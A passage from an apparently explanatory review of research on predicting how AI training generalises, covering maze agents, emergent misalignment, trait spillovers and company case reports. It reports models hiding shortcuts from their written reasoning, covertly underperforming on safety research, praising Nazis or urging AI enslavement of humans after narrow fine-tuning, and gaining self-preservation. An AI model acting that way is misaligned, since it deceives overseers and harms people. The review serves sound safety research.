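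*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of the model into a conditional forecast. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those where it reasons about how to get reward and those where it doesn't:

average reward = p × r + (1 − p) × l

where p is the share of attempts that involve this reasoning, r is their average reward, and l is the average reward of the rest. Suppose that r starts out higher than l, and that reasoning about reward transfers from one task to another while other skills mostly don't. Then training on enough different tasks makes reward-seeking take over, and the smaller p is at the start, the more tasks this requires. These conditions are assumptions, and the post proposes testing them in small language models before trusting the result.

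### Maze agents with two training stages

The prior is easier to measure in agents that take little compute to train. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find colored shapes in small mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other move.

The researchers trained 12 agents, each on a different goal that combined one of three colors (red, blue or black) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They then trained copies of each agent further, each copy on one of the eight red or black goals, which gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 in total. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a color or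 shape that the agents had never been trained to find.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two goals, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested this by giving each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs of objects, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of these predictions were correct, a figure that also covers 190 agents from a later part of the study.

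The agents' preferences showed several patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than color, but not always. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the least influence.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither feature had earned it anything in the second stage.
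- A feature that appeared in both goals became more important and held back the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- Reversing the order of the two goals could change the final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when they didn't.

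Langosco's agent, by contrast, mostly followed color. "Networks prefer shape" would therefore be a poor rule for forecasting, and a forecaster may need to know the specific color, shape and network involved.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict each agent's preferences from its sequence of goals, with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them:

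1. Describe each object by a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has (such as red and cross) and a 0 for the other eight.
2. Calculate the object's value to the agent, v = φ·Sw. S is a table that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how learning about one feature affects the others.
3. Start all ten hidden numbers at the same value, w₀.
4. Simulate the first training stage by repeatedly adjusting w to make the agent more likely to go for its goal. The adjustments stop when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, where τ is a constant that reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals.
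5. If there is a second stage, continue from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Convert the values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) ÷ (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

When the goal is the only object in the training maze, training on it changes the value of any other object φ′ by

[φ′·Kφ ÷ φ·Kφ] × (1/τ − the goal's starting value)

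where K = SSᵀ measures how similar the network treats two features as being. This K does the same job as the K = ηJJᵀ calculated from a model's parameters, but Brown and Young estimated it from behavior.

The table shows what their fitted numbers imply for an agent trained only on a red cross.

| Object | Value before training | Share of the goal's gain | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross (the goal) | −1.38 | 100% | 1.43 |
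| Blue cross | −1.19 | 63% | 0.57 |
| Red ring | −2.03 | 25% | −1.34 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, this agent should reach the cross first 58% of the time, the ring first 9%, and neither 33%.

The formula also explains why an old goal can weaken the learning of a new one. In a new agent, the value of a red cross has to rise from −1.38 to 1.43. In an agent already trained on a red diamond, it starts at about −0.04, because that agent values red. The second stage therefore needs to raise it only about half as far, and the cross shape gains about half as much value.

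### How accurate were the predictions?

Brown and Young fitted all 57 adjustable numbers in S, τ and w₀ to the choices of agents they had already trained and tested. They used the same 57 values for all 298 agents, including the 190 trained on other sequences, with a second, unrewarded object in some of the mazes. To test the method on unseen kinds of training, they fitted it to one kind and predicted another. The table gives the share of error the method removed, compared with assuming that an agent is equally likely to reach either object or neither.

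| Method | New training sequences of familiar kinds | Two-stage training, after fitting only one-stage agents | Training with an extra object, after fitting only agents without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58% | 51% | 58% |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 58% | 47% | 57% |
| Ignoring all but the last stage | 44% | 30% | 48% |

Removing 51% of the error on an unseen kind of training is a good result, because even a method that looked at each agent's actual choices and gave every object the best-fitting value would have removed only about 75%. Taking the first stage into account clearly improved the predictions. Including the order of the stages added little, although reversing it sometimes had a large effect on individual agents. Brown and Young think their method may not fully capture the effect of order.

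The method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 88% or 79% of cases in the data used to fit it, depending on how the researchers counted attempts in which the agent reached neither object. They don't report this figure for kinds of training outside that data.

The method predicted the goals of agents with new training histories, but only for a familiar network in familiar mazes. Someone using a different network would first have to train and test some agents to estimate S, just as the yeast researchers had to grow 60 mutants in salt before they could predict how the rest would do. For a language model, they would also have to decide which features to list, and the model's goals may not divide into features as neatly as "red" and "cross".

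Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence with a given set of objects, so they had no replicates for estimating how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

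## Predicting the traits of fine-tuned language models

Brown and Young chose the objects in their mazes, so they could list everything their agents might come to value. No one can make such a list of a language model's tendencies, and fine-tuning on one narrow task can change tendencies that seem unrelated to it.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each request was answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or explanation. As expected, the fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous or illegal advice.

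On eight such questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful or hostile to people. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

Few people seem to have predicted this. Before publishing their first results in 2025, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the outcome. Those researchers did not expect it, according to a post by co-author Owain Evans quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Once the results were public, some people called them obvious.

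In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Training on either version of the insecure data rewarded the same flawed code, so a forecaster who described the pressure as "write insecure code" would have made the same prediction for both models and been wrong about one of them. Betley and colleagues suggest that the models turned out differently because of the intent that the answers seem to show.

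### How stable is the effect?

Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also found it in a model with no assistant training, so it does not depend on how a particular company trains its assistants.

However, the measured rate depends heavily on the test. Asking the model to write its answers as Python code raised the rate in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected when they answered in prose. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which changing the judge or the cutoff substantially changed the rate for the same answers.

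Small features of the training data matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that a few good examples seemed to undo it, but mostly because the answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, repeated rounds of training could make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Predicting how persistent the misalignment would be would have required knowing that answer length mattered.

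### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a general way to predict such results. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, which requires it to imitate many characters, real and fictional. Later training turns it into an assistant by refining one character, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would answer the question that way, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

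The reasoning works like the odds calculation in the behavioral selection model, but with characters instead of motivations. Suppose a malicious programmer would put a security flaw in half of all answers, and a helpful programmer would do so in 1 of every 100. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the odds hardly change. This explains why Betley's two versions of the data produced different results.

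These numbers are invented, and real training does not follow the calculation exactly. The calculation implies that a handful of examples would make the Assistant thoroughly malicious, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time after training on 6,000 of them. The persona selection model predicts which way the Assistant will change, but not by how much.

Its account of the insecure code also explains the result after the fact. If the training had had no effect outside coding, someone could have explained that too, by pointing out that careless programmers write insecure code and most of them mean no harm. A defender can fairly reply that the flaws in these examples look deliberate, but a forecaster has to make that judgment before seeing the result.

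The model makes predictions that researchers can test. For example, a developer may want an assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to answer "I don't know" when asked for them will make it more willing to lie in general, because the answer is untrue. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should not have this effect.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning draws on characters the model has already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model on any of four unrelated kinds of harmful data used the same pattern in its internal activity, which was present before any fine-tuning. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no harmful training raised the rate to as high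 as 45.4%.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the original model's internal activity while it read a test question could predict how well the fine-tuned model's answers to that question would score. This may help a developer predict where misalignment will appear, once earlier cases have shown what to look for.

It is less clear why a model becomes broadly misaligned instead of just learning to write bad code. Inductive bias may be part of the reason. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* mentions a finding that a generally misaligned solution consistently reaches a lower loss on narrow harmful data. If so, gradient descent would tend to favor that solution even though the data don't require it. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the explanation as still contested.

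Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their persona selection model explains. An AI might have aims that don't belong to any character it imitates. A commenter on *The persona selection model* singles out the question of whether language models will stay like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning.

### A matrix of spillovers

Emergent misalignment is one surprising case, and a forecaster needs to know how well predictions do across many. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, chose 24 traits, such as power-seeking, cooperation, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and willingness to claim sentience. They raised each trait in turn and measured what happened to the other 23. The result is a table of spillovers:

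S(A → B) = score on trait B after raising trait A − score on trait B before

Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The researchers then converted the scores to standard deviation units so that they could compare traits.

The researchers used three models: one with 9 billion parameters, the same model before its assistant training, and one with 120 billion parameters. They strengthened the traits in up to four ways: telling the model to show the trait in a system prompt, showing it eight examples, fine-tuning it on 50 example answers, or using reinforcement learning.

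Spillovers to other traits were typically about a quarter as large as the change in the targeted trait. Some were worrying. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62.

The table shows how well different forecasts predicted the spillovers from fine-tuning on example answers. The scores are rank correlations, so 1 means the forecast put every spillover in the right order and 0 means its order had no relationship to the results.

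| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Average effect of fine-tuning the same model for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
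| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse spillover, from B to A | 0.18 |

The forecast in the third row is a baseline that ignores which trait the developer is training. It predicts, for instance, that power-seeking will change as much as it usually does when someone fine-tunes this model for other traits. This forecast did as well as running the system prompts, so a large part of the spillover was a general effect of fine-tuning. In the 9-billion-parameter assistant, the usual changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and the model before assistant training. Fine-tuning for any trait seems to have partly undone the assistant training.

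The best forecast came from repeating the experiment on other models. It beat the lazy rule, but a developer has to fine-tune those models first, which makes sense if they are much cheaper to train. System prompts are cheaper still because they require no training.

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the outcome without seeing any results. Hunter and colleagues gave it the trait definitions and test questions and, in most conditions, a theory to apply, such as the persona selection model. Its scores ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35, and no theory did clearly better than letting Claude choose its own method. Its most accurate forecasts got the direction of the change right 64% of the time.

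Human psychology was most useful for predicting traits with a close human counterpart, such as narcissism, and it failed badly for cooperation. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, but fine-tuning the models for cooperation made them less agreeable and less caring toward users. A correlation between two traits in people doesn't show how training one will affect the other.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive". In its favor, the traits formed three clusters that partly resembled human personality and appeared in all three language models. One cluster included narcissism, power-seeking and claims of superintelligence. But the clusters accounted for only about half of the variation. The researchers also ran almost every combination of trait, method and model only once, so they can't tell how much of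 the remaining error is due to chance.

### Asking the model

A model's predictions about itself were poor in Hunter's experiment, and they are no better when the question is about its present behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models questions such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objected, and compared their replies with their behavior in nine sets of tests.

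The correlation between models' predictions of their own behavior and their measured behavior was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models were given the exact test questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). The average measured behavior of other models was a much better predictor (0.53). Models also described themselves too favorably. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some of its predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the model was partly describing its earlier behavior.

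### Why supervised and reinforcement training spread differently

Hunter's two training methods often raised the same trait but had different side effects. Even within the same model, the rank correlation between the two methods' side effects was only 0.42.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, which in this experiment came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer written to show cooperation also has a certain length, tone and degree of caution, and the model learns these too. In the reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the reward was a judge's score for the trait. This method can only strengthen tendencies that already appear in the model's answers.

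The researchers did not isolate the cause of the difference, but a side experiment suggests that the source of the examples matters. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on three other models' answers, which were not meant to show any particular trait. Its traits tended to move toward those of whichever model had written the answers. The correlation was 0.90 for one model, 0.71 for another and 0.38 for the third, which was no better than chance.

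Only reinforcement learning produced spillovers that were roughly the same in both directions. A G matrix is symmetric, since A's covariance with B equals B's covariance with A. If spillovers were symmetric too, a developer could train one model for power-seeking, see which harmless traits rose, and avoid training for those. The spillover from one trait to another correlated with the reverse spillover at 0.56 under reinforcement learning but only 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but fine-tuning for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12.

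The matrix K = ηJJᵀ from the comparison with Lande's equation may explain part of this. Reinforcement learning trains directly on the average score for a trait. In a small step, training on trait A changes the score for B as much as training on B changes the score for A. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains on the probability of particular texts, and the texts for A and B differ in style, so the two effects need not be equal. The explanation is only partial because K changes over the many steps of a real training run.

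### From one subject to another

Predicting how far one trait spreads to other subjects is easier than predicting which traits will change. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, find that it now gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions, and then try to predict how often it will give unsafe advice about home repairs.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the two rates are related by a simple formula:

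Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate in the subject used for training and p_out is the rate in the other subject. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. On this scale the relationship between the two rates is a straight line with intercept α and slope β.

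The slope from medical to home-repair advice was around 0.6. With an intercept of −0.6, which is an invented value, the line gives these forecasts:

| Unsafe medical answers | Position on the bell curve | Forecast position for home repairs | Unsafe home-repair answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.37 | 9% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.60 | 27% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.17 | 57% |

The researchers fine-tuned five models from four families to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice. They varied the learning rate widely for all five, and for one they also varied the amount of data and the length of training. For a given pair of subjects, the results mostly fell close to one line, even though the models differed in size and design. Models trained for less time or with a lower learning rate were lower on the line. They gave less unsafe advice about home repairs mainly because they had learned less from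 the medical data.

To test how well the line forecasts, they fitted it to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. They scored the forecasts with a version of R² that works like the skill formula given at the start. The baseline is the fifth model's own average rate, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² for a model left out of the fit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
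| Forecasts worse than the baseline | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Typical error | 10.1 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |

The typical errors are almost the same, so the difference in R² does not mean that the sycophancy forecasts were much closer to the truth. R² also depends on how much the results vary. The worst score, −6.81, came from predicting the cooking advice of a model trained on extreme sports. The typical error there was only 14.3 points, but the model's rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, which made R² very low.

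To make these forecasts, researchers first have to find α and β by fine-tuning several models on the same kind of data and testing them in both subjects. They also have to train the new model and measure p_in before they can predict p_out. The formula applies only to a trait that someone has already thought of, so Betley's team could not have learned from it to check their coding model for praise of Nazis.

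Calibration also depends on how researchers define an unsafe answer. Mukherjee and colleagues scored 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, and classified 25.4% as unsafe under their own rules and 4.3% under Betley's. The slopes were fairly similar, so the pattern does not seem to depend on which rules are used. But a forecast made under one set of rules can't be checked against rates measured under the other.

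A developer can change the slope by choosing which layers of the network to train. The slope from medical to home-repair advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also compared pairs of models that gave unsafe answers at similar rates in the subject they were trained on. Where that rate was at least 50%, training only the last layers typically reduced unsafe answers in other subjects by 28 percentage points. But sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

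### Forecasts of the loss

Developers can forecast the training loss much more directly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected records of 682 real training runs. They showed forecasters the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They scored each forecast's skill against a baseline that repeats the last value seen.

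| What the forecasters predicted | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, in well-documented runs | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward, in reinforcement learning runs | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Loss curves are usually smooth, so much of a curve can be predicted from its first fifth, and a method that uses no information about the experiment does almost as well as the best language model. Reward curves are noisier, and information about the experiment helps more. None of the forecasters could reliably identify runs that would later fail. Showing the language models related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. Hunter similarly found that the best predictor of one model's spillovers was how the same training affected other models.

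These skill scores can't be compared directly with Hunter's rank correlations because they measure different things. The forecasting tasks also differ. Someone predicting the loss knows which number to track and has already seen the start of its curve, whereas someone predicting traits may not know which trait to measure, and the training record doesn't include it. For example, a perfect forecast of GPT-4o's loss on insecure code would not have revealed that the fine-tuned model would recommend enslaving humans.

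Once a developer knows that a data set causes misalignment, the loss may help predict a model's traits. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules on one narrow data set, looking for a model that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. If this result holds more widely, developers can't expect to remove the misalignment just by changing the schedule.

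### Cases from AI companies

The experiments so far used small models or deliberately harmful data. AI companies have also reported unexpected traits in models they were training for ordinary use. How much the companies knew about the selection pressure varied widely from case to case.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a Google training run that was meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them. As with Tryon's rats, the score did not distinguish between the two. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not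 penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI knew much less about what caused a problem in GPT-6 Astra. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions called the work AI capabilities research, and about 10% when they called it safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

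The gap in GPT-6 Astra grew during reinforcement learning. The weaker work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its researchers had the full training record, but they discovered the tendency from the model's behavior and could not trace it to a specific training pressure.

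Anthropic has succeeded in producing a particular disposition by choosing training data for that purpose. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior then fell to about zero in a test built around fictional dilemmas, even though giving good advice is quite different from acting well. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

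The persona selection model predicts this, since someone who gives good ethical advice is more likely to behave ethically. Marks and colleagues had recommended stories about admirable AIs three months earlier, but Anthropic had already trained models on such material, so the recommendation was not a clean forecast. Kutasov and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training the models on cases like those in the test. This improved the test score, but the models did no better in separate audits.
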